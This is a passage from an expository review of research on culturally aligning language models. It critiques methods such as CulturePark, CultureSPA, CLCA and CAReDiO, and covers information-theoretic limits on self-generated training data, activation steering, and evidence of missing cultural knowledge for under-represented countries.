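$$\text{Distance} = \sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{6}(s_d - h_d)^2}$$

By this measure, the CulturePark models came much closer to the national scores than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. But the result depends on the constants. Each constant can cancel the whole error on its dimension, so if a researcher chose them separately for each model and culture, any answers could give a distance of zero. The comparison is fair only if all models share the same constants. Li and colleagues write that they "selected proper" constants but don't list the values.

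Hofstede's scores are also a doubtful standard. Gerlach and Eriksson used the VSM 2013 questions for three of the dimensions in a survey of 22,863 people, mostly students, in 57 countries. Their country scores correlated only weakly with the published ones: 0.23 for individualism, 0.17 for power distance and 0.28 for indulgence. The questions within each scale didn't measure the same thing either. The three scales scored 0.04, −0.71 and 0.31 on a common measure of consistency, for which 0.70 is the usual minimum. A model that answered exactly as these participants did would still be far from Hofstede's scores. Several Arab countries also received updated scores in 2022, according to The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions*.

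### The study with 24 learners

Li and colleagues also tested whether people could learn about a culture from the models. They hired 24 people aged 22 to 25; half chatted with CulturePark models and half with GPT-4. Each learner studied one of six cultures, so there were only two learners per culture and model. (The paper's text names Portuguese among the six, but the results are for Turkish.) Afterwards the learners took a test based on VSM 2013, and the researchers measured how far their answers were from Hofstede's national scores.

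The learners who used CulturePark came closer in all six cultures than those who used GPT-4, with a mean distance of 175.75 against 215.59. They were also more satisfied, with an average rating of 4.33 out of 5 against 3. Many participants found GPT-4 vague even when instructed to speak as a person from the culture, whereas the CulturePark models gave straightforward opinions.

Both groups did badly in absolute terms. If the national scores lie between 0 and 100, a learner whose answers came out at exactly 50 on every dimension would be at most

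$$\sqrt{6 \times 50^2} \approx 122$$

points away from any country. The average distance was larger than this in both groups. For Bengali culture it was about 305 with CulturePark and 340 with GPT-4, which is possible only if some of the learners' scores fell outside the range from 0 to 100.

Scores from so few people are bound to be erratic. If one learner circles 3 instead of 2 on a single question, their score on a dimension moves by 25 to 40 points. Gerlach and Eriksson note that the VSM 2013 manual recommends 50 respondents per country.

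Before the test, each learner talked through a ten-point outline with the model. The learners had never seen the test questionnaire, from Geert Hofstede BV, but the outline follows it closely almost to the end. The outline covers whether having two bosses is harmful, whether a good manager needs a precise answer to every question from a subordinate, and whether one would break a company's rules. A learner could do well by remembering the model's replies, so the study mostly repeats the earlier test of the models with people passing on the answers.

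The satisfaction ratings don't measure accuracy. A learner who knows little about Korea can tell that a model sounds confident, but not whether Koreans actually hold the opinion it gives, so the learner could rate a stereotype as highly as a fact if both are stated confidently.

### Can one model disagree with itself?

Li and colleagues base the role-play on two theories. According to cognitive conflict theory, people think more deeply when they meet a view that conflicts with their own. According to social cognitive theory, as the researchers apply it, people understand a view better when they explain and debate it. Both theories concern people who bring different beliefs to a conversation, whereas Abdul and Lily are played by one model with two sets of instructions.

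Their disagreement depends heavily on those instructions. In the uncalibrated conversation about working mothers, Abdul praises mothers who work. Lily says she has "a different opinion", but then repeats his point that the children don't necessarily suffer. In free chat, where the characters talk without self-guidance prompts, even a calibrated Abdul soon has little to argue about. In the published example, he thanks Lily for her kind words about his devotion to his parents, and she completely agrees with him that making one's parents proud strengthens the family.

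When self-calibration does produce a lasting disagreement, Lily can learn from it, but Abdul can't because his instructions forbid him to change his mind. The paper's main example of a new opinion is Lily's remark about "a balance between family expectations and personal happiness". But CulturePark keeps only the delegate's opinions for training, so the Arabic model is never trained on her remark.

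Li and colleagues also report that 80.8% of the statements they sampled expressed cross-cultural understanding. They got this figure by asking a language model for a yes-or-no judgment on each paragraph. Abdul and Lily often begin by saying that they understand and respect each other's perspective, and the model could easily have counted these courtesies as understanding.

There is better evidence that the conversations produce more varied text. CulturePark's data had a higher diversity gain than CultureLLM's, although this is partly automatic, since adding a reason to a sentence moves it further from the seed than paraphrasing does. CulturePark also compared different pairs of characters by generating Arabic data from 50 WVS seeds. Characters who differed in both culture and gender gave better training data than characters from the same culture, or characters of the same gender from different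 cultures. A published conversation between two Chinese characters, Wei and Lili, suggests a reason, since they agree from the start and keep returning to filial piety, the duty to respect and care for one's parents.

Varied prompting could explain these results without any conflict of beliefs. GPT-3.5 learned from text by people who disagreed with one another, and an objection from Lily may draw out a reply that a plain request for reasons would not. Two characters can therefore bring out more of what one model has learned, but they can't correct it, because Lily knows nothing about Arab families that Abdul doesn't. In one conversation, Abdul explains his view through filial piety, the same idea that Wei traces to Confucius. The English term can describe both cultures, but its use for both suggests that GPT-3.5 applies the same general picture of family-minded societies to each.

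CulturePark allows a different model to play each character, for example GPT-3.5 as Lily and Llama-2 as Abdul, but reports no results for such a pair. A simpler test would replace Lily with a fixed list of objections and put the output through the same filters. If models trained on the filtered output scored just as well, the gain would come from asking Abdul better questions, and a second character would be unnecessary.

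## What happens when the model supplies the cultural answers too?

CultureLLM and CulturePark take their cultural answers from surveys. In three later methods, a model writes the answers or acts out the behaviour. People supply only topics, general descriptions of a culture, or demographic profiles, so the training is almost fully circular. Even so, most of the trained models moved slightly closer to people's survey answers.

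### How CultureSPA picks its answers

Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, assume that models have latent knowledge of many cultures. To find it, their method, CultureSPA, asks the model each question twice. The first prompt tells the model that it is a real person with "your own set of values". The second adds a cultural background, such as Nigerian. If the answer changes, CultureSPA keeps the second answer for training.

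Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, is both the generator and the model being trained. It also writes the questions. For each of the 13 WVS topics, it receives five example questions at a time, three from the survey and two of its own, and produces a new one. Xu and colleagues collected 13,000 questions this way and removed 153 that were duplicates or badly formatted. They didn't remove questions that made no sense, and one of those left is how important it is to the respondent that new technology leads to more income inequality.

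The model then answered the other 12,847 questions by default and as a person from each of 18 countries. If $o_i$ is the default answer to question $q_i$ and $o_i^c$ is the answer for country $c$, the training set for that country is

$$\mathcal{T}_c = \{(q_i, o_i^c) : o_i^c \neq o_i\}.$$

One generated question is about what a person mainly relies on in a moral dilemma. The options are (1) their own moral compass, (2) religious teachings and (3) the values of their community. The paper doesn't print the model's answers, but if the model picked 1 both by default and as a German, and 2 as a Nigerian, CultureSPA would drop the German answer and train the model to pick 2 when the prompt gives it a Nigerian background.

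This rule kept 62,127 answers, about 27% of the total. Answers changed most often for Asian and African countries, and on religion, security, corruption and the economy. They changed least for the United States, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that the model's default is biased towards American culture.

The only outside information in these data is the wording of 260 WVS questions, without their answers, and even the wording hardly matters. When the researchers used one question per topic instead of all 260, the trained model's average score fell from 67.29 to 67.28.

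### Does a changed answer reflect a real difference?

Naming a country can lead a model to produce accurate information about its people, but it can also lead to a stereotype. The table continues the moral dilemma example, again with invented answers.

| Default answer | Answer as a Nigerian | Most common answer in Nigeria | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Keeps a real difference |
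| 1 | 2 | 1 | Keeps a stereotype |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Drops a real similarity |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Misses a real difference |

CultureSPA compares only the first two columns, so it can't distinguish a real difference from a stereotype. It also leaves out everything Nigerians have in common with the model's default, so the data probably make Nigerians look more unusual than they are. When the model lacks the information that Nigerians differ, its answer stays the same and the training data contain nothing to correct it. The uncalibrated Abdul in CulturePark is a similar case.

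As a simple check, the researchers could apply the rule to the 260 real survey questions, for which they have the Nigerian answers, and count how many of the changed answers move towards the survey and how many move away. They should also compare the size of the change with the real difference. If the model's rating of the importance of God rises from 3 to 10 for a country whose usual answer is 7, the change is in the right direction but exaggerates the difference. Xu and colleagues had the data for this check but report only overall scores.

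Xu and colleagues' most relevant experiment compares three training sets of equal size: answers that changed with the country, answers that stayed the same, and a random mixture of both. Training on the unchanged answers raised scores for only a few countries, such as Canada, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, and clearly lowered them for Asia and Africa. The mixture did better, and the changed answers did best. Xu and colleagues conclude that unchanged answers are more likely to be biased and that answers adapted to the country are more likely to be accurate.

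The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Training on changed answers teaches a model to respond to the country's name, while training on unchanged answers teaches it to ignore the name, which would do harm even if all those answers were correct. The better scores show that responding to the name brings the model's answers closer to the correct ones more often than not, but the changes may still include many stereotypes.

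Xu and colleagues also found that the trained model more clearly reproduced the survey's division of the 18 countries into two groups, one containing North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand, and the other containing the rest. A model that had learned only a crude contrast between the West and everyone else would produce the same two groups. The researchers acknowledge that naming a culture brings out both "biased and accurate knowledge", but they did not examine their data for stereotypes.

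### CultureSPA's gains, and what real answers add

The test is the WVS itself. For each country, $a_i$ is the most common survey answer to question $i$ and $r_i$ is the model's answer. The score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - r_i)^2}}{D_{\max}}\right),$$

where $D_{\max}$ is the largest possible distance. A score of 100 means that the model always gives the most common answer.

The researchers trained two variants. The culture-joint variant, one model trained on all 18 sets with the country named in the prompt, raised the average score from 66.22 to 67.29. The culture-specific variant, a separate model for each country, reached 66.75. Xu and colleagues suggest that joint training helps a model learn how cultures relate to each other. But the joint model also saw about 18 times as many examples as each culture-specific model. When it was limited to a fifth of the data, it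 scored 65.52, lower than the 66.22 achieved without training.

Scores rose for 14 of the 18 countries. Kenya gained 2.6 points and Nigeria 2.4, but the United States gained 2.2, so the benefit wasn't confined to neglected cultures. Scores for Ethiopia, Germany, China and New Zealand fell.

A longer prompt did as much as the training. It gave the untrained model the names of the three cultures most like the target culture and the three least like it to consider. This raised the average to 67.50, and training with CultureSPA added only 0.27 to that, which fits the idea of latent knowledge. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they chose the names. They list Ukraine, China and Bolivia as the three most similar to Thailand, which looks more like a calculation than a common-sense choice. If they calculated similarity from WVS answers, the longer prompt contains some survey information.

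The researchers also tried the Self-Alignment prompting method, which shows the model five similar survey questions with the country's real answers. This makes it possible to compare self-made answers with real ones:

| Country | Country named in the prompt | The same, after CultureSPA training | Country named, with five real answers and no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 67.08 | 67.74 | 74.26 |
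| Bolivia | 60.42 | 62.78 | 68.77 |
| India | 63.14 | 63.92 | 69.27 |
| China | 65.51 | 65.10 | 71.00 |
| Nigeria | 60.46 | 62.81 | 58.59 |
| United States | 70.31 | 72.54 | 64.97 |
| Average of all 18 | 66.22 | 67.29 | 67.33 |

The averages are almost equal, but the results vary greatly by country. For Thailand, Bolivia, India and China, the real answers added between five and nine points, while CultureSPA added at most about two. The model seems to have lacked information about these countries that its own answers couldn't provide. For the United States and Nigeria, the real answers lowered the scores, perhaps because a small model copies the examples too closely.

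### Acting out everyday life in five cultures

*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych, 2025) introduces CLCA, a method that generates behaviour instead of survey answers. It draws on research into how people learn a culture by imitating others, receiving instruction and understanding what others intend.

GPT-4 first moves an existing social scene to another culture, for example from a bar in London to a teahouse in Suzhou, and gives the characters local names. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B then plays both characters, each with a private goal. After the conversation, a model writes down the intention behind each turn and, when its confidence is high, the cultural expectation that explains it. GPT-4 also removes poor conversations, partly by judging whether they fit the culture. Only 509 conversations remained across China, Germany, Japan, Mexico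 and the UK.

In a published example, a security guard in a Chinese shopping mall directs a tourist to the restroom and offers to go with him. The model explains the offer as respect and courtesy towards someone ten years older, "as is customary in Chinese culture". A guard anywhere might make the same offer. The model added cultural explanations of this kind to 53% of the intentions in Mexican conversations and 45% in Chinese ones, but to only 30% in British ones. It may have treated British behaviour as normal and Mexican behaviour as needing a cultural explanation.

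This approach uses more outside information than CultureSPA. Some scenes start from Social Chemistry, a collection of social norms, or from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide. The prompts also describe each culture in terms of Hofstede's dimensions, so characters from China are said to come from a "highly hierarchical" and "highly restrained" society. Gerlach and Eriksson's results cast doubt on such labels. The prompts also use labels from the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which is based on the WVS. The generator therefore receives a rough summary of results from the survey that Liu and colleagues use as the test, though not the answers to individual questions.

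For the test, they took the 44 WVS questions on social values, norms and stereotypes. Each model answered them as 1,000 people per culture, with the age, education, occupation and other details of real respondents. The researchers then compared the spread of the answers with the survey:

$$D = \frac{1}{44}\sum_{i=1}^{44}\sum_k P_i(k)\log\frac{P_i(k)}{Q_i(k)}$$

Here $P_i(k)$ is the share of the model's answers to question $i$ that choose option $k$, and $Q_i(k)$ is the share in the survey. A value of zero means the two distributions are identical. Unlike a comparison of averages or most common answers, this measure penalises a model that leaves out minority opinions.

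Liu and colleagues trained seven small models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The table shows the two results that differed most, the number of models that improved, and local raters' judgments of the cultural explanations.

| Culture | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | Qwen2.5 7B, before → after | Models that improved | Cultural explanations that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.596 → 0.546 | 0.569 → 0.592 | 6 of 7 | 75% |
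| Germany | 0.672 → 0.494 | 0.461 → 0.461 | 7 of 7 | 61% |
| Japan | 0.572 → 0.502 | 0.505 → 0.505 | 7 of 7 | 92% |
| Mexico | 0.539 → 0.463 | 0.451 → 0.439 | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| UK | 0.627 → 0.551 | 0.422 → 0.444 | 4 of 7 | 89% |

Llama 3.1 8B improved the most, from 0.601 to 0.511 on average, and the share of individual answers it predicted correctly rose from 32% to 40%. Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse, from 0.482 to 0.488, but before training it was already closer to the survey than any of the seven models were after training. Training helped least often for the UK, where three of the seven models moved away from British answers.

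German raters rejected 39% of the cultural explanations, more than raters from any other culture, yet Llama's German answers improved the most. A better survey score is therefore weak evidence that the training material is true. The rating study was small, with five conversations and two raters per culture, and some raters gave opposite verdicts on the same material.

Control experiments with Llama 3.1 8B help explain the gain. Training on conversations about mathematics, which contain almost nothing cultural, raised the average to 0.582, about a fifth of CLCA's gain. Conversations about cultural facts from Wikipedia had no effect, and role-play about local foods and festivals made the result slightly worse. Clearly, something in the social conversations other than factual knowledge about the cultures helped. GPT-4's filtering also mattered, since the unfiltered conversations gave only 0.564.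 A further control would be to train on Mexican conversations and test on German answers. If that worked equally well, the model would have learned to talk more like a person, but nothing specific to Germany.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their data could contain "biases, stereotypes, or unrealistic interactions and caricatures", and they call for larger studies with people from each culture.

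### CAReDiO's two scores

CultureSPA selects answers with a simple comparison. *CAReDiO* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each answer on how representative it is of a culture and how distinctive it is. A model writes questions and several possible answers, keeps the answer with the highest combined score, revises the question and repeats the process. The resulting dataset covers 15 cultures.

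The first score measures how much an answer $y$ to a question $x$ strengthens a rater's belief that it comes from culture $c$:

$$\Delta_c(y \mid x) = \log p(c \mid x, y) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

The method averages this over more than 20 raters, but a language model plays all of them. Most are ordinary citizens with the demographic details of real WVS respondents, and the rest are experts on the culture and foreign researchers.

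By Bayes' rule, the score equals $\log p(y \mid x, c) - \log p(y \mid x)$, which compares how common an answer is in the culture with how common it is in general. Suppose 80% of Japanese people and 40% of all people give one answer, while 2% of Japanese people and 0.1% of all people give another. With natural logarithms, the common answer scores $\log 2 \approx 0.7$ and the rare one $\log 20 \approx 3.0$. The formula favours answers that identify a culture, which stereotypes do very well. The danger of favouring stereotypes is smaller in practice, because the published prompt asks the raters to judge from 1 to 5 how representative a point is.

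The second score uses embeddings to compare an answer with reference answers written by the generator, one for the target culture and one for each of the others. An answer scores highly if it is closer to the target culture's reference than to the rest. A model therefore computes both scores, and model-written text is the standard for the second. The generator's prompts also include an instruction to emphasise what is "distinctive and unique" to the culture. The outside information consists of the respondents' demographic details and a list of topics, such as respect for elders, Hofstede's dimensions and the WVS categories. The data includes no survey answers.

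Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models have incomplete and biased knowledge of cultures, and they expect agreement among many raters to reduce the bias. They cite cultural consensus theory, which holds that agreement among knowledgeable people shows what a culture believes. But agreement is good evidence only if the raters don't all make the same mistakes. In their own check, GPT-5 played seven roles and answered survey questions for several countries. Two roles agreed about 80% of the time, but a single role matched the most common human answer only about 59% of the time. So two roles must have given the same wrong answer on at least about a fifth of the questions. Taking the consensus of all seven roles raised accuracy by only 1.3 points.

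The researchers give filial piety for China and inclusiveness and diversity for the United States as examples of what their dataset captures. These are real values, but they are also the first ones many outsiders would name.

People did check some of the output. Native speakers from each culture rated CAReDiO's data as more accurate and more important than other datasets, and raters in the US, China, Japan and Poland preferred the trained model's answers. Their ratings are a better check than a model judge's. But a culturally neutral answer scores only 2 out of 5 on the rating scale, just above an answer that conflicts with the culture. If a Polish person would answer a question much as anyone else would, a truthful answer gets a low score.

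The table compares Qwen2.5 7B after training on CAReDiO's data with the same model before that training. The earlier version was only prompted to act as a chatbot from the country.

| Test | Source of the correct answer or rating | Prompt only | CAReDiO |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Survey respondents | 64.96 | 65.26 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Survey respondents | 55.83 | 56.23 |
| CulturalBench, easy version | People who compiled the test | 72.38 | 73.48 |
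| CulturalBench, hard version | People who compiled the test | 36.73 | 40.20 |
| Prism, open questions (1 to 5) | Model judge | 3.36 | 3.87 |

The training added less than half a point on the two surveys. The largest gain was on Prism, where a model judge rates open answers. That gain accounts for about two thirds of the rise in the overall average. The pattern varies by model. Gemma 3 27B, a larger model from Google, gained 3.4 points on GlobalOpinionQA and very little on Prism. GPT-4.1 gained 2.9 points on GlobalOpinionQA but lost 0.2 on the WVS.

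Qwen needed only 100 training examples per culture to reach the best Prism score. So few examples can teach a model to mention cultural details whenever it answers, which the judge rewards, but they can hardly teach it much about Poland or Nigeria.

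## Can a model learn anything about a culture from its own output?

A model that trains on its own text can't gain new facts about a culture. It may still learn to use facts it already has, which could explain why CultureSPA's self-generated answers slightly raised its scores. The possible improvement depends on how much information about a culture the model contains but leaves out of its ordinary answers. Several studies have found such unused information, but others have found that models lack it, especially for countries that rarely appear in training text.

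### The limit on information

A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, makes the limit exact. Let $C$ stand for the facts about a culture, such as the share of Jordanians who agree with each of a thousand statements. These facts shape the text that people write, the text shapes the generator $G$, and the generator writes the synthetic data $S$:

$$C \to \text{text} \to G \to S$$

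The *mutual information* $I(C;S)$ measures, usually in bits, how much the data reduce an observer's uncertainty about the culture on average. It is zero if the data have nothing to do with the culture. The inequality is

$$I(C;S) \le I(C;G),$$

so the synthetic data can't contain more information about Jordan than the generator does. The proof splits up the information in $G$ and $S$ together in two ways:

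$$I(C;G,S) = I(C;G) + I(C;S \mid G) = I(C;S) + I(C;G \mid S).$$

The term $I(C;S \mid G)$ is the information the data would add for someone who already had the generator. It is zero because the generator had no other access to Jordan while writing. The last term can't be negative, so $I(C;S)$ can't exceed $I(C;G)$. Random sampling makes the data more varied, but random numbers contain no information about Jordan.

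Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this inequality to synthetic data of all kinds. They conclude that a model can gain information from such data only if a signal from outside the model enters the process. In cultural training, the survey seeds $W$ can be that signal. The bound then becomes

$$I(C;S) \le I(C;G,W) = I(C;G) + I(C;W \mid G).$$

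The term $I(C;W \mid G)$ measures what the survey adds to the generator's knowledge. Answers that the generator would have guessed add little, and the total can't exceed the information in the answers, which is at most about 100 bits for CultureLLM's 50 answers per culture.

In mathematics, a proof checker can supply the outside signal, since it rejects a false proof no matter who wrote it. No program can check whether a description of how Jordanians mourn a relative is accurate. A model used as a judge can help only to the extent that it has information about Jordan that the generator lacks.

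The bound is looser when the generator and the trained model differ. A weak model can learn new facts from a stronger one. But the trained model can't end up with more information about the culture than the two models and the survey had between them.

### Why behaviour can still improve

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model could get better by training on its own output without learning anything new. Models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one, so a developer can have a model write many answers to a question and then fine-tune it on the one it rates highest.

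Huang and colleagues call this *sharpening*. In their experiments, picking the best of 50 answers often raised accuracy on reasoning tasks, even when the rating was only the probability the model assigned to the whole answer. Fine-tuning on the selected answers also helped.

Sharpening works only if the model sometimes produces a good answer and rates good answers above bad ones. In the researchers' mathematics tests, correct answers tended to have a higher probability. For questions about a culture, the most probable answer may be a stereotype, and sharpening would then make the stereotype more frequent.

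*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives a more general objection to relying on the inequality. Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who would immediately see everything that follows from the data. A real learner has limited computing power and may benefit from seeing the same information rearranged. This may be why CultureLLM's rewordings helped.

### Answers with and without a country

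*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) gives the best-known evidence that a model can have cultural knowledge it doesn't use. When the researchers asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange", but when they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", the usual colour there. GPT-4o had the local fact but didn't use it when the language of the question was the only cue.

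The researchers call the difference the *explicit–implicit localization gap*. They measured it with nearly 12,000 questions for Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States, each with one American and one local option. For Turkey, the explicit condition used a question in English with a cue such as "I live in Turkey", and the implicit condition used the question in Turkish without a cue. The share of correct answers was usually more than 10 percentage points higher with the cue. The gap was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and 22 for the larger 27B version. It reached 68 points for Aya 8B, a multilingual model, in Bengali.

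These figures probably overstate the amount of unused knowledge. The conditions differ in language as well as in the cue, so a model that reads Bengali badly will show a large gap regardless of how much it knows about Bangladesh. Many of the questions also test little cultural knowledge. One is whether the user is more likely to live in Chicago or Istanbul, and the cue "I live in Turkey" almost gives the answer away. Without a cue, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions, which is reasonable when it has no way to tell where the user lives.

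The results for Gemma 2 9B by type of question show how much this matters:

| Questions | No cue | No cue, with steering | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which city the user lives in | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Which name the user has | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Food, customs and laws, written by an OpenAI model | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| CulturalBench, an existing cultural test | 75% | 77% | 86% |

Naming the country added 57 points on cities but only 11 on CulturalBench. Even the smaller gain must have come from knowledge the model already had, because the country's name contains no facts about food or festivals.

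### Steering a model from the inside

The steering column shows what happened when the researchers changed the model's internal activity instead of the prompt. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, its activations. Veselovsky and colleagues recorded the activations $h$ for questions with and without the country cue and took the difference between the averages:

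$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with cue}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without cue}}.$$

They then added a multiple of this *steering vector* to the activations while the model answered questions that contained no cue, so that $h' = h + \alpha v$. A vector derived only from questions about names also raised the score on questions about cities, from 43% to 67%. An average of the vectors for other countries helped too, which suggests that the model has a general mechanism for adapting answers to a place. On CulturalBench, however, the vectors added only two or three points.

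Naming the country in the prompt also made the models' texts more alike. The researchers had models write 30 versions of each of 24 short texts, such as a bedtime story or a recipe for a local dish. For Gemma 2 9B, the average similarity between versions rose from 0.337 to 0.368 when the prompt named a country. GPT-4o also judged the texts from prompts that named a country to be more stereotypical. Training a model on such texts could therefore teach it both correct local details and a narrower picture of the culture.

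Steering mostly avoided these effects. The steered texts were almost as varied as those without a cue. GPT-4o rated them less stereotypical than the prompted texts in all five languages except French, and more faithful to the culture in all except Turkish. The margins were often small compared with the uncertainty, and nobody from the five countries rated the texts.

Some published examples would probably not have satisfied such readers. The model described a traditional dance while steered with each country's vector in turn. With the Turkish vector, it described the dabke, which it placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. With the vector for Bangladesh, it described Bharatanatyam, a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India. In both cases, steering moved the answer to roughly the right region, but the model described a more familiar dance.

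Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a more selective method in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*. It relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to break a model's activations down into thousands of features that each tend to stand for one concept. They fed Gemma 2 9B statements about 22 countries and looked for the features that best indicated which country a statement was about. One feature responds to olives and is common to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. The researchers then strengthened the features typical of a chosen country while the model wrote.

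Two models judged the steered texts against texts from prompts that named the country. Steering won 48% of the comparisons on faithfulness to the culture and lost 24%. It won 53% and lost 17% on how rare the cultural details were. Khanuja and colleagues infer that models have more knowledge of uncommon customs than prompts bring out, but add that this varies by culture. Steering won 19 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness for Thailand and lost three, whereas it won five for Egypt and lost eleven.

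The comparison may favour steering. For each country, the researchers chose the lowest steering strength at which the steered texts scored higher than the prompted ones for cultural content. If they used the same texts for the final comparison, this choice gave steering an advantage. Rarity also does not reliably indicate knowledge, because a custom the model made up would look very rare.

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) derives its vectors from dilemmas whose two options represent opposite values, without using information about any country. Such a vector can push a model towards either value, but someone still has to find out which way and how far to push it for a particular country, such as Egypt.

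### Knowledge that depends on the language

Some cultural knowledge may be easier to reach in the local language. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested about 80 models on questions from 13 places, in English and in the local language. Models often did better in English, but that could simply mean they understood English better. To separate the two effects, the researchers estimated each model's ability $\theta$ on culture-specific (CS) and culture-agnostic (CA) questions and subtracted one language gap from the other:

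$$\text{KnowledgeGap} = (\theta_{\text{CS, local}} - \theta_{\text{CS, English}}) - (\theta_{\text{CA, local}} - \theta_{\text{CA, English}})$$

In 98% of the combinations of model and place, the model did better on cultural questions in the local language, after accounting for its general skill in each language. If this is right, CulturePark leaves some of the model's knowledge unused by having Abdul speak English.

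The calculation assumes that translation doesn't change a question's difficulty. A question about a local dish may become harder in English because the dish's English name is clumsy, and that would also produce a positive gap. The gap also doesn't measure how much a model knows overall, since a model that knows very little about Nepal can still do slightly better in Nepali than in English.

### "The Culture Funnel"

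These methods can only bring out knowledge that a model acquired from its training data. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) argue that the data often don't provide cultural knowledge. The researchers, from the AI company Cohere's research lab, had a language model tag 5.6 million samples from ten datasets for cultural content. The table shows one dataset for each stage of training, from the long initial stage on web text to the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions, prefer good answers and reason.

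| Stage | Dataset | Samples with cultural content | The same, humanities and arts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65% | 88% |
| Instructions | Dolci Instruct | 12% | 49% |
| Alignment | UltraFeedback | 18% | 36% |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% | 26% |

Much of the fall occurs because almost nine tenths of the reasoning samples are about mathematics. The share of samples with cultural content also drops when only the humanities and arts are counted, but the reasoning figure there is based on only 73 samples. Later training stages can still include a lot of cultural content, as in the Aya Dataset, whose prompts come from a large international community of volunteers and where 68% of the samples have cultural content.

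The tagging method exaggerates the drop in cultural content between pretraining and the later stages. The researchers tagged whole documents in the pretraining data but only users' prompts in the later stages, assuming that a cultural answer needs a cultural prompt. A long web page is much more likely to mention a custom than a one-line question. The researchers also took 100,000 English documents from CulturaX and 10,000 from each other language, so smaller languages have far more weight in the 65% figure than in the full dataset.

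The tags are uncertain. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between the model's cultural tags and the human majority was 0.61 for Hindi, 0.27 for English and 0.11 for traditional Chinese. The human annotators often disagreed with each other too. The definition of "cultural" is broad enough to include a sample because it asks for a Brazilian Portuguese translation of "Final confrontation between the knight and crescent king".

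Even if the percentages were exact, they would show only that culture is scarce in the later stages of training. A model pretrained on a lot of text about cultures and then trained on mathematics might well have cultural knowledge that it rarely uses. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much cultural knowledge the later stages erase.

Their own fine-tuning experiment is consistent with this. They added labels for topic, place and type of cultural content to a small model's training samples, without adding any cultural text. The model's accuracy was 8 points higher on a test of social norms and 1 point lower on a test of everyday cultural facts than when it was trained on the same samples without labels. The labels seem to have helped the model use the knowledge it already had, but they didn't teach it new facts.

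*The Culture Funnel*'s better evidence of missing knowledge is geographical. Of the 50 places that appear most often in the cultural samples from CulturaX, only one is in Africa and only one is in South America.

### Questions that models can't answer in any language

A more direct way to find missing knowledge is to ask models about a place in both English and the local language. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) does this with over 220,000 multiple-choice questions from 86 countries, mostly from local school, professional and licensing exams. It separates questions about widely documented regional facts from those about facts found mainly in local sources. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of the 23 models tested, answered 86% of the first group correctly and 75% of the second. The drop was similar or larger for the other three leading commercial models.

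The researchers call a question *knowledge-dark* if the 23 models together did no better than chance in either language. This was true of 13.6% of the regional questions. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of dark questions. One of the best models may still be able to answer a dark question, since most of the 23 are weaker open models whose wrong guesses pull down the average. But neither a prompt nor a change of language raised the group as a whole above chance.

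*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) reports a similar result using open-ended questions about one of Nigeria's largest peoples. For six of the eight models in the study, cultural knowledge scores didn't differ significantly between English and Igbo. The Igbo answers were often less fluent, but the models lacked the knowledge in English too.

These findings are compatible with the more hopeful ones of Zhang and colleagues, who left out models that did poorly on any set of questions and included no sub-Saharan African language among their 13. Models probably have a good deal of unused knowledge about Japan or France and much less about the Igbo. If so, data that models write themselves will help least with the cultures where researchers most want it.

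Knowing facts about a culture may not be enough for a model to describe it well, either. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) examines how models describe communities that live on both sides of a border, such as the Hani or Akha. Descriptions scored 8.50 on average when the model had answered a factual question about the community correctly and 8.35 when it hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The factual questions needed only a yes or no, so lucky guesses may have hidden a real connection. Still, adding a survey answer to the training data may correct a model's reply to that question without changing its stories about the same people.

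### An invented example with 1,000 answers

A small example with invented numbers shows how the source of the answers affects what a model learns. Suppose that 60% of a population agrees with a norm, but the generator believes that 90% do. A researcher trains a model on 1,000 answers, of which a share $p$ are "agree". If the model answers "agree" with probability $q$, its average loss is

$$L(q) = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q).$$

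The loss is lowest at $q = p$, so a perfectly trained model reproduces the proportions in its training data. The table shows the result for this generator and for another whose estimate of agreement is only 30%.

| Training answers | Model learns, if the generator believes 90% | Model learns, if the generator believes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled from the generator | about 90% agree | about 30% agree |
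| The generator's most likely answer, repeated | 100% agree | 0% agree |
| The survey's majority answer, repeated | 100% agree | 100% agree |
| Answers of individual survey respondents | about 60% agree | about 60% agree |

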